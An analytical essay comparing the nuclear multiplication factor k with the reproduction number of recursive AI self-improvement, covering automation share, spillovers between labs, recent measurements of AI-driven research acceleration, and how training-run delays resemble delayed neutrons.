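The nearest published counterpart of k is the "recursive reproduction number". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines it as the ratio of two effects of a small improvement in AI's research ability. The numerator, the recursive gain, is how much the improvement raises the productivity of later AI development. The denominator, the hardening of the research frontier, is how much the same improvement lowers that productivity by using up the easier discoveries. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the ratio is above 1 and weaken if it is below 1.

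In the standard model, this ratio is r. Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of the factor by which the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, so equal steps on his scale are equal percentage savings. If capability is the logarithm of A (an identification Burtsev does not make), the recursive gain is λ and the hardening is β, so the reproduction number is λ/β. Burtsev also multiplies the gain by the fraction of it that survives testing, training and deployment. The standard model implicitly sets this fraction to 1.

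Burtsev's threshold concerns what happens to a one-off improvement, whereas the chain above began with a permanent addition to research input. If two isolated labs both follow the standard model with λ at 1, and one starts with software that is 1% better, whether its lead grows depends on r. When r is 0.7, the lead shrinks to 0.74% by the time software has doubled and to 0.23% after five doublings. When r is 3, it grows to 1.6% and about 10% at the same points. When r is 1, it stays at 1%. A burst of extra neutrons in a subcritical pile fades in a similar way to the lead when r is below 1, but both labs' software keeps improving in every case.

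Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, come closest to the wording of k's definition. They ask how much a one-unit increase in the capabilities of AI models raises those of the next generation. They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, and multiply the elasticities together. The factor they call the return to R&D equals λ/β when λ and β are constant. If AI does all the research and its contribution rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, the remaining factors multiply to 1, so the whole product is r. Burtsev describes their condition as closely related to his own and independently derived.

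Cunningham and colleagues also express the threshold as a total elasticity, which in the standard model is the exponent 1 + λ − β. This exponent must also exceed 1 for growth to accelerate, but r is the better counterpart of k because it relates one gain in software to another, as k relates neutrons to neutrons. The exponent relates the level of software to the speed at which software improves, so its output is a percentage change in speed, which can't be used directly as the next round's input, a percentage change in level. In the earlier example with an exponent of 1.1 and an r of 1.2, the gains in the chain are powers of 1.2.

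### Gains that pass between laboratories

Neutrons can escape from one lump of uranium into another, so two lumps that are each subcritical alone may be supercritical side by side. Burtsev finds the same possibility in AI research, where one lab's discovery can make another lab more productive. In an illustrative case with two identical labs, a 1% gain at either lab leads to a further 0.7% gain there and a 0.4% gain at the other. Each lab is subcritical by itself, with a reproduction number of 0.7. But if both gain 1%, each then gains a further 1.1%, 0.7% from its own work and 0.4% from the other's, and the gains grow with every round.

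When the labs differ, a simple sum doesn't work, so Burtsev puts all the transfers into a matrix and uses its spectral radius, the factor by which the fastest-growing combination of gains multiplies each round. He then compares how long hypothetical research environments take to get from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly broad competence across many kinds of task, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs far better still. Three closed labs take about 6.1 years, although the leading one starts exactly at the threshold. Three labs that share their advances freely take about 2.8 years, although each starts below the threshold and their research effort is 20% lower. Burtsev chose the parameters to separate the mechanisms, so these times are not forecasts.

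An r measured for the whole field may therefore not hold for a single company. A lab that closed itself off would lose the gains it used to get back through its competitors' work, so its own r could be below 1 even if the field's was above 1.

### The three regimes side by side

The chain explains why neutrons and software behave so differently when k and r are equal. The table assumes that k and r stay constant, that the pile has no outside source of neutrons, and that AI does all the research on fixed hardware.

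| Value of k or r | Number of neutrons | Growth rate of software | Level of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Shrinks exponentially until the reaction dies out | Falls towards zero | Keeps rising, but more slowly than any exponential, eventually as t^(1/(β−λ)) |
| Exactly 1 | Stays constant | Stays constant | Rises exponentially |
| Above 1 | Rises exponentially | Rises | Rises super-exponentially |

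The number of neutrons rises and falls with the growth rate of software. The level of software results from that growth over time. A constant number of neutrons corresponds to a constant percentage gain per month, which means the level of software grows exponentially.

Neutron populations and software differ most below the threshold. At k = 0.7, a population of 1,000 neutrons falls to about one after twenty generations. With r = 0.7 and λ = 1, software eventually grows as t^2.33, where t is the time elapsed. Each time t doubles, software improves about fivefold and its growth rate halves, so the growth rate approaches zero while software keeps improving without limit.

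"Fizzle" covers a wide range of outcomes for this reason. Forethought's table of growth rates includes an equation in which the speed of progress varies as A^0.5, so A grows as t². If the exponent is 0.999, A grows as t^1000. Both exponents are below the threshold, and in both cases the percentage growth rate falls over time, but few people would call the second case a fizzle.

Feedback can also bring AGI and ASI substantially closer even if the reproduction number stays below 1. In one such scenario of Burtsev's, AGI arrives after about 21 years instead of the 24 it would take without feedback, and ASI after about 74 years instead of 96. The ASI date moves much further because the feedback has had longer to accumulate. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration, since nobody has measured it directly.

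### How fast the doublings change

When λ is 1, the standard equation implies that each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The same rule follows from the definition of r. Each doubling of software requires 1/r doublings of cumulative research, so the work required grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) from one software doubling to the next. The AI workforce also doubles each time, so the time required grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2, which is 2^(1/r − 1).

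While the workforce doubles, the work grows by a factor of 2.69 if r is 0.7 and 1.26 if r is 3. The table compares Forethought's two runs, which start with a one-month doubling time, with the steady case.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 41 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| 3rd | 55 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| 4th | 74 days | 30 days | 7.6 days |
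| 5th | 100 days | 30 days | 4.8 days |
| All five | about 300 days | about 150 days | about 74 days |

All three columns end with software 32 times better than at the start, but the cases diverge after that. With r at 0.7, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take about four and a half years. With r at 3, the equation puts every later doubling within eight days after the fifth, which only means that r must have fallen or something else must have intervened by then.

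A supercritical pile has no such column. At constant k, its neutrons take the same time to double every time, however large k is. The growth rate of software does follow a formula like the one for neutrons if one doubling of software counts as a generation:

growth rate after n doublings = initial growth rate × (2^(1 − 1/r))ⁿ

This has the form N₀ × kⁿ. The number in the place of k is 0.74 when r is 0.7, 1 when r is 1, and 1.59 when r is 3. It crosses 1 when r does, but it is not the same number as r. A neutron generation also stays about the same length, while a software "generation" gets shorter as the growth rate rises. Software growth is then faster than exponential, because each generation multiplies the growth rate and the next one arrives sooner.

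None of this depends on how fast software was improving initially. Burtsev therefore argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a supercritical loop. Suppose one field has an r of 0.7 and first doubles in a month, while another has an r of 1.2 and first doubles in a year. Under the rule, after 300 days the subcritical field has improved 32-fold, while the supercritical field has not yet doubled and needs more than six years to catch up. A chart of either field's first year would mislead readers about its later progress, and only a comparison of successive doubling times would correct that impression.

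### Whether k = 1 should mean linear growth

One reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 report questioned the inference behind its "intelligence combustion" case, which is that roughly exponential growth in the world economy implies a k of about 1. The reader treated AI's capacity as the accumulated return from successive investments, with each return k times the previous one. If k is 1, every investment adds the same amount, so capacity grows linearly rather than exponentially. The reader also could not see how any constant k would make capacity grow faster than exponentially.

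The arithmetic is right, and it matches the r = 1 column in the table of percentage gains, where the total rises by one percentage point per round. The disagreement is about the unit. Adding ten units per round to a capacity that started at 100 brings it to 200 after ten rounds, whereas adding 10% per round makes the growth exponential and brings it to 259. Growth can also be faster than exponential, because a factor above 1 makes the percentage gains keep rising.

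Chalmers's idea of equal increases in intelligence also confused the reader, because it can be read in two ways. If each generation of machines adds a fixed number of units, the growth is linear. If each adds a fixed percentage, r = 1 and the growth is exponential.

Yudkowsky's link between exponential growth and a value of 1 therefore holds for r, but not for k as physicists use it. The link does not show that returns in the world economy are about 1, because exponential growth implies r = 1 only if research input grows solely because of what research has produced. The number of researchers also rose for other reasons, including population growth, and an outside input that grows exponentially can sustain exponential growth even when r is well below 1.

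Neither k nor r includes the length of a round, so neither is enough to tell how fast something grows. A savings account that pays 2% a year multiplies money by 1.02 each round, which is more than the k of 1.0006 in Fermi's pile. But each of the account's rounds takes a year, so the money takes about 35 years to double, while the neutrons in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes.

### Fuel, neutrons and fire

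In 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed in writing how abruptly AI would advance. A commenter objected that a nuclear pile has two variables, the amount of fissile material and the number of neutrons. The material determines k, and therefore whether the neutrons multiply out of control, regardless of how many there are at the moment. In the simplest models of self-improving AI, the commenter said, the only variable is intelligence, which is used to make more intelligence, and there is no separate multiplication factor that anyone can adjust. The commenter suggested that fire might be a better comparison, since there is either enough heat to keep the reaction going or there isn't.

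The commenter is right that the standard model with full automation has one changing quantity, A. But the model also has two constants, λ and β, which describe how well researchers work in parallel and how quickly the field runs out of easy discoveries. These constants correspond to the fuel, because they alone determine r. The current level of software doesn't affect it. If AI systems took over the research with software ten times better than expected, progress would start at a different speed, but r and the regime would be the same. In this respect the model resembles a nuclear pile more than a fire. Whether a fire catches can depend on how much heat is already present, since a damp log that a match can't light will catch from a bigger flame.

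Fire is the better comparison once r or the share of research that AI can do depends on how good AI already is. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the fraction of each gain that survives the development process rises with capability. The reproduction number starts at 0.75 and, under unchanged rules, passes 1 as the systems improve, much as a flame heats the wood next to it until that burns too. Grace's image of adding intelligence to a pile of intelligence also fits this case better than it fits the standard model.

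*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* draws a distinction that helps separate the two comparisons, although the paper does not use it for this purpose. Better efficiency means more AI labour on tasks that AI can already do, like more neutrons in the same pile, while better capability brings new tasks into the loop, like adding uranium. The same research can produce both, so in this analogy the neutrons would also enlarge the pile.

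## Partial automation and outside inputs below the threshold

In the chain of percentage gains, research received a single addition at the start, and AI did all the later work. Real laboratories, however, hire more people and buy more chips every year, and people still do part of the research. The closest nuclear counterpart is a pile with k below 1 and a source that keeps supplying neutrons. Its reaction settles at a steady level instead of dying out, and that level rises steeply as k approaches 1.

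### A subcritical pile with a neutron source

*Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, a page from the Department of Energy (DOE) textbook, works through an example in which a source adds 100 neutrons per generation to a reactor with k = 0.6. The first generation has 100 neutrons. Those lead to 60 in the second, and the source adds another 100, for a total of 160. The third generation has 196 and the fourth 218. After about ten generations the number levels off at 250, because 250 neutrons lead to only 150 in the next generation and the source adds the other 100.

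The same reasoning works for any source S and any k below 1. At the steady level N, each generation must equal the source plus whatever the previous generation led to:

N = S + k × N, so N = S / (1 − k)

Engineers call 1/(1 − k) the subcritical multiplication factor, M, which is a different number from k. DOE's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* calculates that M is 2.5 when k is 0.6 and 71.4 when k is 0.986. A source of 1,000 neutrons per second therefore maintains a level of 2,500 in the first reactor and 71,400 in the second. Both reactors are subcritical, so the neutron level in each would fall toward zero without the source.

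Near the threshold, small changes in k have large effects. In an example from DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication*, k rises by about half a per cent, from 0.9901 to 0.9950, and a detector's count rate rises from 42 to 83 neutrons per second. The rate roughly doubles because the gap between k and 1 roughly halves.

A reactor close to the threshold also takes longer to settle. Each generation closes a fraction 1 − k of the gap between the neutron level and its final value, so the level comes within 1% of that value after about nine generations when k is 0.6 and about 330 when k is 0.986. According to *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, the neutron population typically takes one or two minutes to reach its new level, and longer near criticality. Under many startup procedures, operators therefore raise k in small steps and wait after each one.

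### The inverse plot and the first Chicago pile

These pauses let operators predict where a reactor will become critical before it gets there. They use 1/M, which equals 1 − k and falls to zero when k reaches 1, because M itself grows without limit. Operators divide the count rate from before the first step by the count rate after each later step, and plot the results against the position of the control rods.

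Suppose the counter reads 100 at the start and 125, 167 and 250 after three equal steps. Dividing the first count by each reading gives inverse values of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The counts rise by more at each step, but the inverses fall on a straight line that reaches zero at the fifth step, so an operator who wants to stay subcritical stops at the fourth. Real plots usually bend because equal movements of a rod do not change k equally, so operators update the prediction as they go.

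Enrico Fermi's team used the same principle in Chicago in 1942. They stacked graphite and uranium in layers, and each new layer raised k by making the pile larger. A few uranium nuclei split spontaneously, which provided a weak source of neutrons. The team measured the neutron intensity as the pile grew, plotted a quantity that would fall to zero at criticality, and extended the curve, which reached zero at about the 57th layer. They stopped building there. Yudkowsky had this forecast in mind when he contrasted Fermi's knowledge of neutrons with what anyone knows about improving minds.

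Neutron-absorbing rods kept the finished pile subcritical until 2 December, when the team drew out the last rod in stages. After each withdrawal but the last, the neutron count climbed and then levelled off, as Fermi had calculated it would; after the last, it kept climbing. Because the count rose with every withdrawal, the team could tell whether the pile was critical only by leaving the rod still and seeing whether the count levelled off.

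### Software growth with an outside source

The AI counterpart that follows is a derivation from the standard equation, not a result that its authors state. It's easiest to measure growth in doublings per year. Suppose that AI does all the research and that hardware doubles c times a year. Research input is hardware multiplied by software, so if software doubles g times a year, research input doubles c + g times. In steady growth, each doubling of research input yields r doublings of software:

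g = r × (c + g), so g = rc / (1 − r)

This has the same form as the formula for the pile, with r in place of k and rc, the growth that hardware would produce without feedback, in place of the source. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or about 1.7 times a year. If that continued under full automation with r at 0.7, software would double four times a year, a sixteenfold annual improvement. The loop would still be subcritical, and software growth would fade if the hardware stopped growing. The formula does not apply when r is 1 or more, because no steady growth rate exists.

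If people still do some of the research, better software raises only part of the research input. A common model is the Cobb–Douglas form, in which research input is AI labour raised to the power s, the automation share, multiplied by all other inputs raised to the power 1 − s. A 1% increase in AI labour then raises research input by s%, however much AI labour there already is. A fixed s leaves out the possibility that AI labour is a poor substitute for the other inputs, in which case s falls as AI labour becomes abundant.

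One doubling of software now adds only s doublings to research input. If the outside inputs (people, and hardware for both AI labour and experiments) would by themselves double research input c times a year, steady growth is:

g = r × (c + s × g), so g = rc / (1 − r × s)

The multiplication factor of the loop is therefore r × s. If r is 1.5 and s is 0.3, the factor is 0.45, and feedback amplifies the trend by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. In the next table, r stays at 1.5 and the outside inputs double research input once a year.

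| Automation share (s) | r × s | Amplification | Software doublings per year | Inverse of amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.82 | 2.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 10 | 15 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 | 1 | no limit | no steady rate | 0 |

The last column gives an inverse plot for AI research, which falls in a straight line to zero at s = 2/3. In general, the threshold is at s = 1/r. Here r is like the k of a pile with its control rods fully out, and s is like how far people have withdrawn them.

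An r above 1 is therefore compatible with steady trends today. While AI contributed almost nothing to its own development, s was close to zero, and exponential growth in staff and hardware could sustain exponential growth in software whatever the value of r. The absence of an explosion so far doesn't show that r is below 1, just as a quiet pile with its rods in doesn't show that the fuel is poor. Someone who overlooked AI labour could also overestimate r. In the row with s at 0.3, they would divide 2.73 doublings of software by one doubling of research input and get an r of 2.73.

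Fermi could draw this plot more confidently than anyone could for a real laboratory, because his source was steady and he knew what he had added to the pile. A laboratory's staff and hardware grow at changing rates, and nobody has measured s directly.

The pace of software also takes time to settle. In the standard equation, the time constant depends on λ and the growth of outside inputs but, unlike the pile's, not on how close r × s is to 1. Settling takes more software doublings near the threshold, just as it takes more neutron generations in the pile, but each doubling takes proportionally less time, so the two effects cancel. With λ at 0.6 and outside inputs tripling research input every year, the pace closes about half of the remaining gap each year. If s rose from 0.3 to 0.7 within a single year, research would cross the threshold long before the tenfold speed-up in the table appeared.

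### How automation offsets diminishing returns

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that automating research can offset the diminishing returns to ideas, and that growth becomes explosive if feedback overcomes them.

In the standard equation for software alone, with outside inputs fixed, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give r = 1.5. Without automation, each doubling of software lowers its growth rate by 24%. With an automation share s of 0.3, each doubling also supplies enough extra AI labour to raise the growth rate by 13%, so the net fall is 14%. On a logarithmic scale, the AI labour cancels 45% of the original fall, which is again r × s, and at s = 2/3 it cancels all of it.

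Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which advances in each research sector help the others and higher output pays for more research. A simple simulation fitted to trends in AI reaches a singularity within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of research in the other sectors. That result also depends on the other sectors and on reinvestment, so it can't be used as a value for the software loop alone.

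Hardware growth is only partly an outside source if better AI earns money that buys more chips. It is as if the neutron source grew stronger whenever the reaction in the pile did. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the technological one and put the threshold at a sum of 1. They consider it self-evident that such effects are already occurring within single firms, but note that investors still finance most of the laboratories' spending. If investors put in more money when models improve, r × s understates the full feedback.

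### Why the automation share is not the share of code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, its AI model, had written more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May. But s is the response of research input to a little more AI labour, and it can be small even when AI writes all the code. The 80% figure is therefore not a reason to set s at 0.8, which would put the loop past the threshold for any r above 1.25.

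Suppose writing code takes up a fifth of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous. The project then takes four fifths of the time, a speedup of 1.25 times. AI now writes 100% of the code, but doubling the AI labour saves no more time because there is no coding time left to cut. In this extreme case s has fallen to zero. Something similar has already happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers became the constraint as Claude produced more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process is sped up, the remaining parts limit the total speedup.

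The extra code may also be less valuable. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a guess that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code become less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. A reader questioned this, since the 90% figure was supposed to count only code that people commit to the relevant repositories. Counting only committed code excludes code nobody wanted, but people also commit tests, tools and small conveniences that they would never have spent a day writing by hand.

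Spending is a better guide to s. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard economic result that if a firm divides its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Such a firm would move money towards any input that returned more per dollar, until the last dollar spent on each input bought the same amount of research. So s is roughly the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems to do research. If the firm misjudges what AI labour is worth, the share reflects its beliefs rather than the true value.

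The laboratories don't publish this share, but the available clues suggest it is small and growing very fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.1% to 10%. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on AI labour is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's AI spending rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, which would come to $150,000 over 250 working days.

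Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that laboratories report the capital share of their research spending. This would help, but capital normally includes both the chips used for experiments and those that run AI researchers, and only the latter belong in s. The difference is large. One estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' survey of the data is that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used the rest.

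Their parameters also suggest how large the AI share of spending would have to be, though they do not make this calculation themselves. They cite older estimates of how many extra copies of an AI researcher a gain in capability is worth. Combined with their other figures, these estimates give a threshold between about 51% of spending and just over 100%, which no laboratory can reach. They warn that the estimates are out of date and come from two studies with different tasks.

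### When AI helps with only some of the research

Using a single s assumes that research is uniform, but AI may be very good at improving some algorithms and useless for others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a growth spurt, in which the loop exceeds the threshold for a time and then drops below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only the second. Doubling the efficiency of the second process cuts the total cost by a quarter. Doubling it again saves only another eighth of the original total, and even making the process free would only halve that total. The feedback weakens with each improvement because the process that AI cannot improve makes up a growing share of the cost.

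*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this comparison, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train in the shortest time. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements far more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. On a task like this, s would be high for the first few hundred dollars and near zero soon afterwards. The data on the agents' progress come from a single run on one task, and a newer model might find improvements that these agents could not.

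### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also try to estimate a value for the whole loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three factors. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research input have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much one more point on the index raises research input. The third is how many points the index rises as algorithmic efficiency improves, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain. The product exceeds 1 if one point raises research productivity by about 15%.

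The paper compares this with experience using two versions of Claude that are 16 points apart. When the older one came out in February 2025, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. The paper compares only this 9% with the 15%, but multiplying the three factors gives a loop strength of about 0.56. By the formula above, that would amplify a steady trend about 2.3 times.

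Several of these inputs could move the result across the threshold. The authors think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research, so the true figure may be well below 0.56. But the average hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each point would have been worth 19%, enough to exceed the threshold. The result depends just as much on the return to research. One estimate they list is tenfold yearly progress in algorithms instead of threefold, and substituting it alone would raise the loop strength to about 1.2. In a July note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

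Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reached a lower figure in September. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means the multiplication factor, his estimate puts it between 0.1 and 0.2, where feedback adds at most a quarter to the trend. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises his argument that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that returns diminish, and that progress shows no sign of accelerating. The last point is weak evidence about r, for the reason given above, but good evidence that r × s was not close to 1 while the trend was steady.

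The same month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research AI performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and was fully autonomous in none of the areas measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that AI systems help to grade work done by AI. The 26% is a share of tasks, so, like the share of code, it is not a value of s, but it does show how quickly s might be changing.

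At that point Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. By early November, the company had disclosed in documents for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that meeting that definition requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Days later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it extensive access to private data. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) quotes the assessment's central finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

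METR's range is wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the company's early warning threshold as early as July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version, concludes that Anthropic has already met its definition of dramatic acceleration.

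A neutron count can double because the source is stronger or because k is higher, and the dispute over METR's finding is about the same distinction. Sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, object that the public evidence lacks rigour and that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster than its capabilities, which would correspond to a stronger source. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

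Taken at face value, those numbers mean that AI has raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. If feedback was negligible before and the pace has now settled, the formula gives r × s = 0.44. Neither condition is safe to assume. If the pace is still rising towards a higher level, the true value is larger and could already exceed 1. The true value could also be smaller, because AI can speed up research without any feedback from better software. For example, a laboratory that moves many chips from other uses to running AI researchers gets a jump in research input from AI labour, but the jump comes from the chips and would happen once even if software never improved again.

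Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Fermi's team left the control rod still to test whether the neutron count compounded. A laboratory could run an equivalent test by freezing its staff, its chips and the range of tasks it gives to AI, then seeing whether software growth slowed or kept accelerating. No laboratory has done this, and all three are now changing at once.

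## Generation time, delays and the sharpness of the threshold

The earlier formula for a neutron population counts generations, not seconds. If the generation time, the average time that one round of the feedback loop takes, is T seconds, the number of neutrons after t seconds is:

N = N₀ × k^(t/T)

The multiplication factor k sets the growth per generation, and the generation time T determines how fast that growth happens in seconds. A shorter generation makes a supercritical reaction grow faster and a subcritical one die out sooner, but it can't change whether a reaction is supercritical or subcritical. When k is only just above 1, the population needs about 0.693/(k − 1) generations to double. With k at 1.0006, that is about 1,155 generations, however long each lasts.

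In the standard equation for software, the constant δ likewise sets the pace without affecting r. Pace alone can matter a great deal. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University points out that AI might make research run ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress, along with many of the dangers of an explosion.

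### Delayed neutrons in the Chicago pile

The two-minute doubling time of Fermi's pile depended on delayed neutrons. According to Yudkowsky, k was 1.0006, and the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. About 0.6% of fission neutrons are delayed because they come from the later breakdown of short-lived fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, k was 0.9946, so the pile could not have sustained the reaction without the delayed ones. If prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, would then have taken 1.4 seconds.

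These figures are consistent. If 1,155 generations pass in a tenth of a second, each lasts about 87 millionths of a second. If the same number take two minutes, the average generation lasts about a tenth of a second. The 0.6% of neutrons that are delayed must arrive about 17 seconds late to raise the average that far, which is plausible because fission products release them over seconds to minutes.

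The formula for a subcritical pile with a source also describes this reaction, because the pile is subcritical on prompt neutrons alone and the delayed neutrons act as its source. Each delayed neutron starts a chain of prompt neutrons that totals 1/(1 − 0.9946), or about 185 neutrons, before it dies out. The chain's fission products later release about 1.11 new delayed neutrons. The reaction therefore grows by 11% about every 17 seconds and doubles in just under two minutes.

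This slow loop determines how fast the reaction grows as long as k stays below about 1.006. Above that value, the prompt neutrons can sustain growth without the delayed ones, and the pile is prompt critical. The k of Fermi's pile was only about half a per cent below this threshold. Yudkowsky remarks that if Fermi had relied on the neutron graph to keep behaving as before, or had added more uranium out of curiosity, the result would have been disastrous for the University of Chicago. Nobody could have told from the two-minute doubling time alone that a slightly larger pile could double hundreds of times faster.

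### Gains that wait for a training run

Software research also produces some gains that work at once and others that work only after a delay. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, treats several improvements as immediate, including better prompts (the instructions a model receives), better use of tools, and quantization, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. New training methods take effect only after a training run, which in early 2025 lasted about three months for a leading model.

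Developers can make large, immediate gains by improving a model after its main training, with techniques such as fine-tuning (a short round of further training), prompting and scaffolding (the program around a model that lets it use tools or work through a long task). *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) cites an analysis in which one such innovation often improved performance in particular domains as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase would.

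Ord doubts that these gains could sustain an explosion by themselves. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's finest chips takes decades. But the shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. He expects that a fixed model repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold would make some improvements, but thinks it very unlikely that they would continue for long.

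The chain of percentage gains gives an AI counterpart of the prompt k. Suppose, with illustrative numbers rather than estimates, that r is 1.2 and that 30% of each round's gains wait for the next training run. The immediate part of the loop then has a factor of 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, which is subcritical. A 1% gain leads to a further 0.84%, then 0.71%, and so on, for a total of 6.25% including the first 1%. Each 1% of gain also leads to 0.36% that has to wait, or 2.25% over the whole chain. When the next model is ready, those delayed gains start a new chain 2.25 times as large as the last, so progress accelerates, but at a pace set by how long training takes.

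The next table puts this example beside the Chicago pile.

| | Chicago pile | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for the whole loop | k = 1.0006 | r = 1.2 |
| Share that arrives late | 0.6% | 30% |
| Factor without the late share | 0.9946 | 0.84 |
| Total of one fast chain | 185 | 6.25 |
| Factor per slow round | 1.11 | 2.25 |
| Fast part sustains itself above | k = 1.006 | r = 1.43 |

The last row shows that delays would matter over a much wider range in AI than in a pile. Raising k by 1% from the critical point would take a pile past prompt criticality. In the AI example, the loop would still depend on training runs for any r from 1 to 1.43. A high enough r would remove that dependence even if most of the gains were delayed. If r is 3 and 60% of the gains have to wait, the immediate part is 1.2, which is still above the threshold of 1.

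The example assumes that each fast chain finishes before the next model is ready. That assumption is safe in the pile, where a slow round lasts about 200,000 times as long as a fast one. But in the standard equation, a gain in software takes several further doublings to have its full effect, and those doublings might easily take longer than a training run. The fast chain would then be incomplete when the next model arrived, and the factor per training run would be below 2.25.

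Yudkowsky called AI self-improvement "prompt" if it didn't have to wait for chip factories, so gains that need three months of training could still count as prompt. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware is fixed, and the training run is usually the longest wait that remains.

### Whether retraining prevents an explosion

Eth and Davidson consider the objection that training time would hold back an explosion. If each AI can design only a somewhat better successor, and each successor needs months of training, the cycle can repeat only a few times a year. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

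They argue that if training became the bottleneck, developers would have a strong incentive to find gains that did not need retraining, through prompting, scaffolding and short fine-tuning, or to learn how to modify parts of an existing model. They also argue that training runs can get shorter. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The developer could use a factor of three to finish in about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful system. Developers also partly choose how long a run takes, weighing the value of finishing early against the price of computing power. Finishing early is worth much more when progress is fast enough to make a new model obsolete within weeks.

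Eth and Davidson acknowledge that every approach that avoids long training runs might fail, or that r might stay high only if runs stay long. A developer who uses efficiency gains to shorten a run cannot also use them to build a better model, so shortening runs leaves fewer gains to drive the loop.

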